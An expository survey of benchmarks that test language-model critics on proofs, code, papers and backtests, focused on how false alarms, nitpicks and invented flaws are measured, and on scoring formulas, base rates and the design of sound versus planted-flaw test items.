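# Benchmarks for Language-Model Critics and How They Penalize False Criticism

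## What a critique benchmark tests and the ways a critic can be wrong

A critique benchmark measures how well a language model, called the critic, finds flaws in pieces of work such as mathematical proofs, computer programs, research papers or answers to questions. For each piece of work, or item, the critic writes a critique, which may contain several flags, each reporting one flaw. The benchmark's makers compare the flags with an answer key, which lists the flaws they count as real in that item. Many benchmarks also include sound items, which have no known flaws and on which the critic should report none.

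The research began because human raters miss mistakes. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a rater who overlooks a mistake rewards it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticize short summaries, then showed the critiques to people looking for flaws in the same summaries. The critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, people found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writer accepted about the same share of their criticisms as valid in both cases (71% against 73%).

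Saunders and colleagues distinguished whether an answer contains any flaw from whether a given critique points out a legitimate one. But their critique task forced the model to criticize even a perfect answer, and they compared their best critic with other critics only on answers in which people had already found something wrong, so the comparison did not test whether critics hold back from criticizing good answers. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, then defined critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". This definition also leaves out restraint, although the benchmark they built around it includes both correct and incorrect answers.

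### One problem, two solutions

An item from Luo and colleagues shows the task. Razors come four to a pack and cost $4.00 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and Heather has a $2.00 coupon. The problem is to find the cost of each razor, in cents, if she buys two packs. The flawed solution counts both packs at full price, subtracts the coupon from $8 to get $6, and divides by eight razors to get 75 cents. A good critique, such as the one a Google model wrote, points out that the second pack is free, so she pays $2 and each razor costs 25 cents. If the solution had instead counted one pack at $4, subtracted the coupon to get $2, and divided by eight to get 25 cents, a good critique would report no flaw.

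A critic can fail on this pair in four ways. It can miss the flaw and pass the 75-cent solution. It can invent a flaw, for instance by objecting to the 25-cent solution because coupons do not combine with sale offers, a rule the problem never mentions. It can raise a nitpick, such as complaining that the correct solution leaves the units off a line. Or it can reject the 75-cent solution for the wrong reason, for example because two packs hold only six razors.

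All four occur in practice. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, hired mathematicians to grade 1,860 steps of model-written solutions to competition problems, and found that the weaker critics marked nearly every step correct. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, read through one small model's failures and found that it missed errors because it repeated the faulty step in its analysis instead of recalculating it.

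A critic can invent a flaw that looks like expert insight. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested critics on backtests, which simulate how a trading strategy would have done on past prices. One critic flagged a sound backtest for unrealistic trading costs and cited as evidence the line that set realistic ones.

Nitpicks are harder to define, because the same remark can be useful to one reader and not to another. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of typos and harmless ambiguities in a proof. An author about to publish may want to hear about them, while someone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds may not. A nitpick can also turn into a false criticism. Zhou and colleagues found that their critic exaggerated points of style into errors of reasoning and rejected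 correct solutions because of them.

A critic's mistake is easiest to overlook when the verdict is right but the reasons are wrong. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a test on hardware code, one model flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.

A single critique can contain both real finds and these failures. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypothetical critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the other makes two minor quibbles and no errors. The first is arguably more useful, but a single accuracy score would rank it lower.

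### The two-by-two table

The simplest scoring method uses only the critic's verdict, flawed or sound, and ignores the text of the critique. Comparing the verdict with the truth gives four cells. "Flawed" is the positive class, the thing the test looks for, like the disease in a medical test. The counts below come from Ulesov and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o mini 48 flawed backtests and 48 sound ones that matched them except for one detail of method.

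| | Critic calls it flawed | Critic calls it sound |
|---|---|---|
| Item is flawed | true positives (TP): 48 | false negatives (FN): 0 |
| Item is sound | false positives (FP): 38 | true negatives (TN): 10 |

The usual rates follow from the cells:

- Detection rate, or recall: the share of flawed items that the critic flags, TP / (TP + FN). Here it is 48/48, or 100%.
- False-alarm rate: the share of sound items that the critic flags, FP / (FP + TN). Here it is 38/48, or 79%.
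- Precision: the share of flagged items that really are flawed, TP / (TP + FP). Here it is 48/86, or 56%.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.72.

A critic that called four out of five sound backtests flawed still got a respectable-looking F1 of 0.72. The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives, so having few of them doesn't directly lower the score. Some benchmarks use the name F1 for a different quantity. Pandit and colleagues, following an earlier mathematics benchmark called ProcessBench, use the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed items and accuracy on sound items. By that formula, the same 96 verdicts score 0.34.

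The only errors with their own cells in the table are missed flaws and invented flaws. If a critic rejects a flawed item for the wrong reason, or only because of a nitpick, the result is counted as a true positive. Scores also depend on whether the benchmark counts items or individual flags. If a critique of a flawed proof contains five flags and only one is real, counting by item gives one true positive and no mistakes, while counting by flag gives a precision of 20%. Barkallah and colleagues report precision and recall both ways, for whole proofs and for single steps.

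### Papers that swap the labels

Barkallah et al., Mahmud, and Ulesov et al. all treat "flawed" as the positive class. Many other papers treat "correct" as the positive class, which changes the meaning of every term.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether Python functions met their stated requirements and reported a high rate of false negatives. They use "false negative" to mean correct code that the model rejects, so they found too much criticism, but a reader following the table above would think they found too little. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise call it a false positive when a judge endorses a wrong answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026), on checking model answers to medical questions, uses the same convention but defines all four cells in words.

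"True positive rate" is the most misleading term. Pandit and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use it for accuracy on correct work, which is one minus the false-alarm rate in the table above. Barkallah and colleagues used the opposite convention from the benchmark's makers when they ran their own method on *Hard2Verify*, so "positive" refers to opposite verdicts in two papers about the same 200 solutions. The safest check is to look at the denominator, because a false-alarm rate divides by the number of sound items, whatever a paper calls it.

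### Why precision depends on the mix of items

Detection rate is measured only on flawed items and false-alarm rate only on sound ones, so changing the proportion of flawed items doesn't change either rate. Precision, the share of flagged items that are actually flawed, depends on both kinds and can fall sharply when flaws are rare.

Take a critic that detects 80% of flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and give it 1,000 items. If half are flawed, it flags 400 of the 500 flawed items and 50 of the 500 sound ones. Of its 450 flagged items, 400 are really flawed, a precision of 89%. If only 5% are flawed, it flags 40 of the 50 flawed items and 95 of the 950 sound ones, and precision falls to 40 out of 135, about 30%. The critic is no worse than before, but seven in ten of its accusations are now false. In general, with a share *p* of flawed items, detection rate *d* and false-alarm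 rate *f*,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Benchmarks tend to sit near the end of this range where flaws are common. Half of the backtests in Ulesov and colleagues' test are flawed, as are 42% of the steps in *Hard2Verify*. Carefully prepared work may contain far fewer flaws, and a balanced benchmark will then overstate the critic's precision on it. To get back to 89% precision when 5% of items are flawed, the critic in the example would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

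Some critics do have false-alarm rates that low. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice a false premise in a user's request for a recommendation. Across 11 models and 400 matched pairs of requests, the average false-alarm rate was 0.55%, but the models caught only 49% of the false premises. If 5% of requests were flawed, those averages would give a precision of about 83%. Language models therefore don't always over-criticize, and on this task their main error was failing to point out false premises.

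### The critic that flags everything

A critic that calls every item flawed without reading it has a detection rate of 100%, so a benchmark that scores only detection ranks it first. Its false-alarm rate is also 100%, and its precision equals the share of flawed items in the test. On a balanced set, its usual F1 score is still 0.67. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on flawed items and its accuracy on sound ones, is 50%, and the harmonic mean of those two accuracies is zero.

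Ulesov and colleagues compared four models under the same instructions. Three detected every flawed backtest, but their false-alarm rates were 0%, 17% and 79%, so detection rates alone would not have distinguished them. Current benchmarks still miss such differences. For example, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in research papers and measures recall, but acknowledges that it does not directly assess precision. Precision is hard to assess because a comment on a passage without a planted error may be a hallucination or may identify a genuine fault already in the paper.

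A critic can raise its recall by flagging more, even if it doesn't flag everything. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs. Barkallah and colleagues ran their checker up to eight times on each proof and rejected the proof if any run found an error. Under that rule, extra runs can only add flags, so recall tends to rise and precision tends to fall. If the critic with the 10% false-alarm rate ran eight times, and its errors were independent across runs, it would reject 57% of sound items.

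Training a model to flatter less pushes it toward criticism, and a detection score cannot show whether the model has become more candid or more prone to criticize sound work. When Ulesov and colleagues changed only their main model's assigned role, from auditor to skeptical reviewer, it still caught all 48 flawed backtests, but its false alarms on the 48 sound ones rose from zero to five.

How heavily a score should punish false alarms depends on what the critique is for. Elasky and colleagues want verdicts that can serve as training rewards. For them, accepting a wrong answer is the worse error because it rewards bad reasoning, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. A team reviewing backtests, however, has to investigate every false alarm. Ulesov and colleagues make the choice explicit by scoring a critic as its detection rate minus a weight times its false-alarm rate.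 With a weight of 0.25, GPT-4o mini scores 0.80 and a critic that flags everything would score 0.75. With a weight of 1, GPT-4o mini scores 0.21 and the critic that flags everything would score zero, the same as one that never reports a flaw.

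## Choosing the test items: sound work, planted flaws and real errors

Benchmark makers have to decide early whether to include sound items. These are harder to produce than flawed ones, because someone has to establish that a piece of work contains no flaw at all, while a person who plants a flaw only needs to know about that one. Many benchmarks therefore consist entirely of flawed work, so they can measure a critic's detection rate but not its false-alarm rate.

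### What a flawed-only benchmark misses

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A language model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, listed each paper's main claims and then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The finished set has 713 papers with one planted flaw each. The critic reads a paper and flags up to ten passages as containing errors, ranked by importance. It succeeds at a given k if any of its first k passages matches the planted flaw. GPT-5 did best, with a success rate of 9.0% at k = 1, 19.2% at k = 3 and 39.1% at k = 10.

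Under this rule, wrong candidates don't lower a critic's score. An extra passage can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse, so a critic that names the planted flaw along with nine imaginary ones scores the same as a critic that names only the planted flaw. The limit of ten stops a critic from highlighting the whole paper, but an unsure critic still does best to list all ten.

Xi and colleagues use k to represent the reader's effort, and their results at different values of k show how much the length of the list matters. GPT-5 and Grok 4 score almost the same at k = 1 (9.0% against 8.8%), but GPT-5 scores much higher at k = 10 (39.1% against 23.4%). GPT-5 typically listed nine candidates and Grok 4 about five. Dividing each model's success rate by the average length of its list gives a rough success rate per candidate.

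| Critic | Success at k = 10 | Candidates per paper | Successes per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.1% | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 35.2% | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 23.4% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.5% | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.8% | 3.8 | 5.2 |

The model in last place has the highest yield. That doesn't make it the best critic, because later candidates are usually weaker guesses and GPT-5 kept up a similar yield over a list twice as long. A reader would have to check roughly 20 passages for each planted flaw found, whichever model wrote the list. The scores also don't measure how many of the other passages are false criticisms.

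One remedy is to run the critic on the original papers as well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this with 15 unmodified papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and a panel rules on every flag. Without a structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper, and the panel judged 12 of them (9%) clearly false. A benchmark that counted every flagged paper as a false alarm would give nearly every critic a very poor score here. A long paper almost always has something wrong with it, so "clean" can only mean that nobody planted a flaw, and someone has to judge each flag individually.

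### Three benchmarks with sound items

Shorter pieces of work are easier to certify as sound. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of difficult questions with long solutions, which experts either confirmed as correct or marked with their errors. One dataset, CELS, labels single sentences in arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The table shows how two models did on the other four, which contain whole solutions or programs. The original results treat "correct" as the positive class, so the false-alarm rates here are one minus the published recall.

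| Item set | Sound / flawed items | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: detection / false alarms | o3-mini: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 62 / 160 | 56% / 6% | 78% / 0% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 191 / 191 | 96% / 62% | 96% / 45% |
| Modified TheoremQA (mostly mathematics) | 95 / 95 | 94% / 47% | 99% / 23% |
| Python650 (programs) | 316 / 317 | 90% / 40% | 98% / 3% |

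On the science questions, both models would have scored 96% on a test with only flawed solutions, which would not have shown that they also rejected about half of the correct ones. These models are old now, and the rates matter less than how much they vary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-alarm rate was ten times as high on one set of items as on another, so the rate depends on the items as well as the critic.

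The low rates in medicine may be partly due to how the set was built. The sound items are GPT-4's correct answers to exam questions, and the flawed items are its wrong answers to different questions. Recchia and colleagues excluded answers when neither of two clinicians agreed with the official answer, which removed 95 of the 255 wrong answers but only 2 of the 64 correct ones. The sound items therefore probably come from easier questions, which a critic can approve with less risk. In the science and mathematics sets, by contrast, each question has both a sound and a flawed solution.

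In an updated version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best F1 score, again with "correct" as the positive class, was 0.98 on the programs but 0.80 on the science questions.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses real pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that other developers review before merging. It has 500 in which reviewers asked for substantive changes and 500 clean ones in which they didn't, all from 12 popular Python projects. The critic reviews each request as it stood before the first human review, and every flag it raises on a clean request counts as false.

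The best established tool, PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 17%. Zeng and colleagues don't report its results on the 500 clean requests separately, but their other figures imply that it raised almost as many flags on those (about 650) as on the 500 requests that needed changes (672). A third of its flags on the requests that needed changes were correct, so leaving out the clean requests would have doubled its apparent precision. Other tools did worse. Hybrid-Review, which feeds the output of a conventional code analyzer to the model, averaged 7.6 false flags per request when it ran on DeepSeek-R1.

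*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of adding sound items late. It gives models questions with images and tests whether they notice, without a hint, that a question is defective, for instance because the image is missing or contradicts the text. All 3,146 questions in the main set are flawed. The largest Qwen3-VL model ranks first, pointing out 60% of the defects, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

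Li and colleagues then added 639 pairs, each consisting of a valid question and its flawed version, and ran seven models on them. The three Qwen models objected to between 19% and 22% of the valid questions, while the other four objected to between 0.9% and 2.0%. The largest Qwen model, which had led the flawed-only test, had a false-alarm rate of 18.8%. That was about twelve times the 1.6% rate of Claude, the highest-scoring model from another company on the flawed-only test.

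If only 5% of users' questions were defective, the earlier formula would give a precision of 14% for the largest Qwen model and 57% for Claude. Li and colleagues nevertheless keep the flawed-only score as their main result and treat the pairs as a robustness check. They also combine the two kinds of result into a single score, weighted by the quality of the critique. Qwen still comes first on that score, but its lead over Claude shrinks from 12 points to less than 3.

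### Certifying that an item is sound

Benchmarks often treat work as sound just because nobody has reported a flaw in it. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark of security holes in code, takes programs from GitHub, plants vulnerabilities in them and assumes the code had none before. If a critic correctly reports a vulnerability that was already there, it counts as a false positive. This can lower the best critics' scores the most, because they are the most likely to find vulnerabilities that everyone else missed.

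The label can also be narrower than the critic's task. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted a false claim in the material that a model used to answer questions, and labeled each answer by whether it repeated that claim. The judges, however, had to flag any factual error. When people reviewed 25 apparent false positives, they found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. Scoring by the labels alone would have made the judges look overcritical.

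Labels on flawed items are sometimes wrong too. Experts checked 118 of the planted flaws in *FLAWS* and found that eight were not errors. Some, for example, restated an assumption or drew attention to a limitation that the paper already had. A critic that rightly does not flag one of these is marked down for missing a flaw, which again rewards critics that complain more.

The four benchmarks differ widely in how thoroughly their items were checked. *FLAWS* relies on the conference's peer review. Xi and colleagues note the risk that a model will find a real mistake in the paper instead of the planted one and lose credit for it. Li and colleagues drew on well-known collections of exam and competition questions but didn't trust them, because some questions listed as correct turned out to be ambiguous or contradictory. They kept a question as a valid item only if two validators independently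 approved both the text and the image.

Zeng and colleagues first used review histories to select clean pull requests, meaning those where no reviewer had asked for a change. A language model read each history three times, and they kept the pull request only if all three readings agreed. They then used the SZZ algorithm to look for bugs that the reviewers had missed. The algorithm starts from a later bug fix and traces the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. They removed any pull request found to contain such a bug. Finally, two annotators checked each remaining pull request and settled their disagreements by discussion.

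This procedure catches only bugs that somebody eventually fixed, and SZZ sometimes identifies the wrong change as the source of a bug. But there is some evidence that the labels are reliable. Zeng and colleagues read 100 of PR-Review's false positives about how the code behaves and sorted them by cause. In 48 cases, the tool had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it warned that unpacking a variable could crash the program, although the same set of changes ensured that the variable had the right type. Another 17 treated any large modification as a risk, 13 failed to account for the project's conventions, and 3 objected to deliberate departures from common practice. None of the named categories consists of real bugs that the reviewers had overlooked. But 16 were vague advice, such as a request to verify new logic, which is useless but not exactly false.

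*FindTheFlaws* has the most thorough checks, because its experts had to confirm that the work was right. Two programmers independently judged whether each program solved its problem. They had to supply four test cases that it passed or one that it failed, and a computer-science lecturer settled the 32 disputed verdicts. For the science questions, specialists, most with doctorates, reviewed 191 solutions that were supposed to be correct and revised or rewrote 45 of them. If the benchmark had used the unrevised drafts, some of the critics' complaints might have been justified. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question.

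In CELS, a sentence counts as sound only if no reviewer objected to it, and as flawed only if at least two did. Sentences with a single objection are treated as ambiguous and excluded, which removes 479 of the 2,383 sentences about surgery, or one in five. Excluding them makes the labels more reliable, but they are probably also the sentences a critic is most likely to quibble with, so a false-alarm rate measured without them is likely to be too low for ordinary work.

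### Planted flaws against natural ones

A planted flaw comes with a complete description, because whoever inserted it knows where it is and what it breaks. *Tricky²* (2026) shows how much control planting allows. It started with programs that already contained human bugs and used GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to add exactly one more. The model had to add a bug from a fixed list of types, leave the human bugs alone, and report the new bug's exact character position. The researchers would have preferred bugs that models make by accident, but couldn't collect enough. People can plant flaws too. Contractors inserted bugs into model-written code for McAleese and colleagues.

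Planting flaws also lets test makers vary their severity and find the point at which critics stop detecting them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model had to find planted flaws in programs that predict medical outcomes, using only the programs' answers to its queries. It succeeded in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the same program, in which the effect of one symptom had been reversed. That effect had a size of 0.29, while the other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

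But making a flaw larger doesn't necessarily make it easier to notice. Li and colleagues blurred or distorted key regions of images, covering 20–30%, 40–50% or 70–80% of the region. Average detection rates across 14 models were 18.9%, 19.1% and 18.9%, respectively. Benchmark designers therefore have to check severity against what critics or people find.

The main objection to planted flaws is that they are too easy to catch. Mahmud, for instance, found that models missed real hardware bugs about three times as often as synthetic ones in the same designs. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap for a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers that seem unreliable. The experimenters planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. Fixed rules caught every case of four kinds. The other four depended on a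 language model as judge, and the system withheld 70–90% of those altered answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

Part of the explanation is that the planted errors came from the same checklist the system used to look for errors, while the real mistakes didn't have to fit that list. The study also rescored the correct answers unaltered, and the system withheld between a third and two fifths of them. Some of the apparent success on planted errors therefore came from a general tendency to reject answers, which only the unaltered answers could reveal.

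Planted flaws that look real individually can still be unrealistic as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for the work of human students. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' errors (4.27 against 3.78 on average). But wrong conditions and wrong boundaries made up 68% of the model's errors, while the students' mistakes were messier and more varied. A critic could do very well on such a set by always checking conditions and boundaries.

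Natural errors avoid these problems but bring back the incomplete answer key. The key can include only errors that someone has noticed, and the records of those errors may be poor. Xi and colleagues decided not to use withdrawn papers partly because the withdrawal notes often don't specify the mistake. Natural errors also lack a sound twin, unless someone has repaired the work and changed nothing else. For measuring false criticism, the twin matters more than realism. Mahmud found that critics rejected the correct designs about equally often, whichever kind of bug the designs were paired with.

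### Flaws that give themselves away

Sometimes the planted errors are too crude. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers by deleting or altering key clauses. The first batch was so basic that current models found nearly all of the errors immediately. Other planted flaws leave traces. The rewritten passage may contradict another that still gives the original version, or the style may change suddenly where the new text begins. A critic can use these traces to catch the error without understanding what is wrong.

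Xi and colleagues let the model that planted an error alter passages throughout the paper to keep it consistent. A fresh copy of the same model then judged whether the error was too easy, and another copy tried to find it. They discarded any error that this second copy found. Of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote, 19% survived the first of these filters, 7% survived both, and 5% remained after the files had been turned into readable papers. The drawback is that the surviving errors are the ones that the same model tends to miss. When Xi and colleagues ranked the critics, they left out the results in which the same model had planted the errors and searched for them.

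Benchmark makers rarely choose sound items as carefully as flawed ones. Half of the Python650 set consists of faulty programs chosen because GPT-4 had failed to spot the bug. The other half consists of correct programs for other problems, which were not chosen for looking suspicious. This mix is a demanding test of whether a critic detects flaws, but only a mild test of whether it avoids false criticism. Including correct work that looks wrong, such as a valid but unusual method, would make false criticism harder to avoid.

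Sound and flawed items should also resemble each other in every respect except the flaw. Suppose all the flawed programs in a benchmark are longer than 200 lines and all the sound ones are shorter. A critic that rejects anything over 200 lines will score 100% on detection with no false alarms, but in practice it will reject every long program, including the sound ones. If half the programs in each group are over 200 lines, the same rule gives 50% detection and 50% false alarms, no better than tossing a coin.

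Zeng and colleagues addressed this by choosing clean pull requests that were statistically similar to the others. On average, the requests that needed changes touch 6.3 files and add 124 lines, while the clean ones touch 6.9 files and add 113. The match isn't perfect (4.1 commits against 3.3), and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that matching makes the set less typical of real projects. Pairing each flawed item with its own sound version gives a closer match in length and subject, but the style may still differ. For the science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, experts edited most of the flawed solutions to make the errors subtler, while three quarters of the sound ones kept the model's wording. A critic that can tell human from machine prose could use that difference to guess which solutions are flawed.

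### Assembling a set that can reveal false criticism

The following procedure draws on what worked in these benchmarks and tries to avoid what didn't.

1. Write down what "sound" covers. If critics may flag anything, it isn't enough to know that one particular claim is right. For long work such as research papers, plan from the start to have people judge every flag on the clean copies.
2. Have at least two people certify each sound item independently, and add outside evidence where it exists, such as test cases or later bug fixes. Keep the disputed items in a separate group, since they show how a critic behaves on borderline work.
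3. Make a flawed version of each sound item with the smallest change that breaks it. Give the sound version a harmless edit of the same size by the same editor, so that traces of editing appear in both.
4. Have someone who didn't plant the flaw confirm that it is one. Discard flaws that a weak critic finds immediately, and look just as hard for sound items that a weak critic wrongly rejects.
5. Add a group of natural errors and report the results on it separately. If detection is much lower there, the planted flaws are too easy.
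6. Try to tell sound from flawed items by length, number of edits or vocabulary alone. If a simple rule does better than chance, match the items again.
7. Include enough sound items. If a critic raises no false alarms on *n* of them, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The perfect record of o3-mini on 62 medical items is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%, and it would take about 600 items without a single false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.5%. Running the critic again on the same items adds little. In the test on clinical prediction programs, the three runs on each program always agreed, so the 72 runs were worth only 24.
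8. Show the critic each item separately, without saying how many are flawed, and record every flag it raises on the sound ones.

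## Scoring a verdict of sound or flawed

Many benchmarks score only the critic's verdict, because a program can compare it with the label without anyone reading the critique. But the score depends heavily on the formula used, and a critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

### Two benchmarks named CriticBench

Two different benchmarks share the name CriticBench. The first, from Luo and colleagues (2023), is the source of the razor problem. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) introduced the second a few months later in *CRITICBENCH*. The critics in both studies are long out of date, but the two scoring rules are still in use, and they treat false alarms very differently.

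Each item in the 2023 version is a triplet: a query, a model's response, and a judgment of correct or incorrect. The queries are school mathematics problems, short Python tasks, and questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Google's PaLM 2 models wrote 780,000 responses, and programs labeled them by comparing numbers, running unit tests, or matching the chosen option. Luo and colleagues then looked for convincing mistakes. For the mathematics problems and the misconception questions, they took a model's most frequent wrong answer. For the Python tasks, they took programs that passed most of the tests but failed at least one.

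In the 2024 version, eight models answered questions from 15 datasets on mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and simple algorithms. The critic judges a response, then revises the response using its own critique. Lin and colleagues also checked the labels more thoroughly. GPT-4 reviewed the automatic labels, and people settled the disagreements. One program, for example, had to keep only the words whose length is a prime number. It passed every test but recognized only the primes up to 7, so it would drop an 11-letter word. Its final label is "wrong", but if the labels had relied on tests alone, a critic that spotted this bug would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

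| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 3,234 | 3,825 |
| Share flawed | 50% | 51.6% |
| Labels | Automatic | Automatic, then GPT-4, then people |
| Score for the verdict | Accuracy | F1, with "flawed" as the positive class |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50.8 |
| Calling everything flawed | 50% | 68.1 |

Accuracy penalizes a wrong "flawed" verdict exactly as much as a missed flaw, so the score doesn't show how often a critic made each error. The largest PaLM 2 model scored 54% on code, which could mean that it caught every bug and rejected 92% of the correct programs, or that it approved every correct program and caught 8% of the bugs. Luo and colleagues also treated a missing verdict as a verdict of "correct", so failing to reach a verdict never counted as a false alarm.

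F1 penalizes false alarms much less. Lin and colleagues compared their 17 critics with random guessing and concluded that models above 13 billion parameters had some ability to critique. Calling every answer flawed is a harder baseline, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ever beat it. The largest Llama 2 chat model scored 67.6 under its best prompt, nearly 17 points above random guessing but slightly below the score for calling every answer flawed.

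The relative weight of the two errors is easier to see when the formula is written as F1 = 2TP / (items flagged + items flawed). A false alarm adds one to the denominator, while a missed flaw takes two from the numerator and one from the denominator. On a large test where the current score is *F*, a missed flaw lowers the score about (2 − *F*)/*F* times as much as a false alarm, which is three times as much at *F* = 0.5 and one and a half times as much at *F* = 0.8. Flagging an uncertain item raises the expected score whenever its chance of being flawed is above *F*/2. A critic with an F1 of 0.5 should therefore flag anything with more than a 25% chance of a flaw, even though most of those items may be sound. If the critic were scored on accuracy instead, the threshold would be 50%.

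A critic that flags few responses can therefore get a low F1 even when most of its flags are right. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, flagged 22% of the responses when it gave only a verdict, for an F1 of 41, and 4.8% when it also wrote an analysis, for an F1 of 12. These figures imply that about 70% of its flags were right in both cases. It was a poor critic because it missed most of the flaws, but a model that flagged every response would have scored far higher while raising many more false alarms.

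A false rejection has practical consequences when someone acts on the verdict. Luo and colleagues had models answer each mathematics problem 64 times, discard the answers they judged incorrect, and take a majority vote among the rest. A false rejection here removes a vote for the right answer, which does no harm unless enough of those votes disappear. The filter raised GPT-4's accuracy from 95.8% to 96.2%. The correction stage of the 2024 version has no vote to compensate for a false rejection. Initially, 48.4% of the responses were correct. After revision, the average across 15 models was 46.5%. When the models could revise only the wrong responses, the average was 55.1%. Most of the gap between the two averages is probably due to models changing right answers to wrong ones.

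### A measurement on matched hardware designs

Mahmud measured both kinds of error much more cleanly in November 2026 with *RTLReviewBench*. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, which are small blocks of a chip design written in the hardware language Verilog. Each pair has a correct module and a buggy one with the same specification, inputs and outputs. The correct module passes a simulation test and the buggy one fails it. Code-writing models produced 97 of the bugs by accident, and engineers wrote the other 17 by hand. The critic sees the specification and one module, which it cannot run, and answers "correct", "buggy" or "abstain" with a short reason.

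In total, the 12 critics made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs. Eleven of the 12 missed no more than 3.5% of the bugs, so they differed mainly in their false-alarm rate, which ran from 1.8% to 58.8%. The table shows eight of the critics, with the standard F1 calculated from the published counts.

| Critic | Bugs missed | False-alarm rate | F1 | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.97 | 94.7% |
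| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.97 | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 0.93 | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.94 | 86.8% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.86 | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.76 | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.69 | 36.0% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 each caught 110 of 114 bugs. If only 5% of modules had bugs, 74% of Haiku's warnings would be right, compared with 15% of GPT-5.4's. A larger model or more reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected more correct modules than the smaller Haiku, and extended thinking didn't change Haiku's accuracy.

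Pair accuracy, in the last column, is the share of designs for which the critic judges both modules correctly. A critic that flags everything scores zero, because it gets only one module of every pair right. The same goes for any critic whose verdict depends only on what the two modules have in common, such as a long specification or an unfamiliar kind of circuit. Random guessing scores 25%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36%, but would have scored 43% if its errors on the two modules had been independent, so it tended to give both modules the same verdict.

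Mahmud also sorted the mistakes of five critics by cause. Of their 86 false rejections, 38 came from misreading technical details such as bit widths or the encoding of states. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, rejected a correct multiplier with 98% confidence on the mistaken grounds that shifting a four-bit number would cut off the top bits. The result goes into an eight-bit wire, so Verilog widens the calculation to match. Another 30 concerned timing, resets and similar behavior, where critics often invented requirements that weren't in the specification. Fifteen involved matters such as legal constructs that the critic rejected as bad style. In the last three, the critic contradicted itself, as when GPT-4.1 mini called a module buggy and then explained that it was correct. GPT-4.1 mini made 61 of the 86 false rejections, so the proportions mostly describe that model.

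All 12 critics rejected one supposedly correct module, and they were right. The specification's table of outputs requires a 1 for one combination of inputs, but the module gives a 0, and the simulation test missed the error. Twelve of the 325 rejections counted as false are therefore valid, including one of the two by Claude Haiku 5.5.

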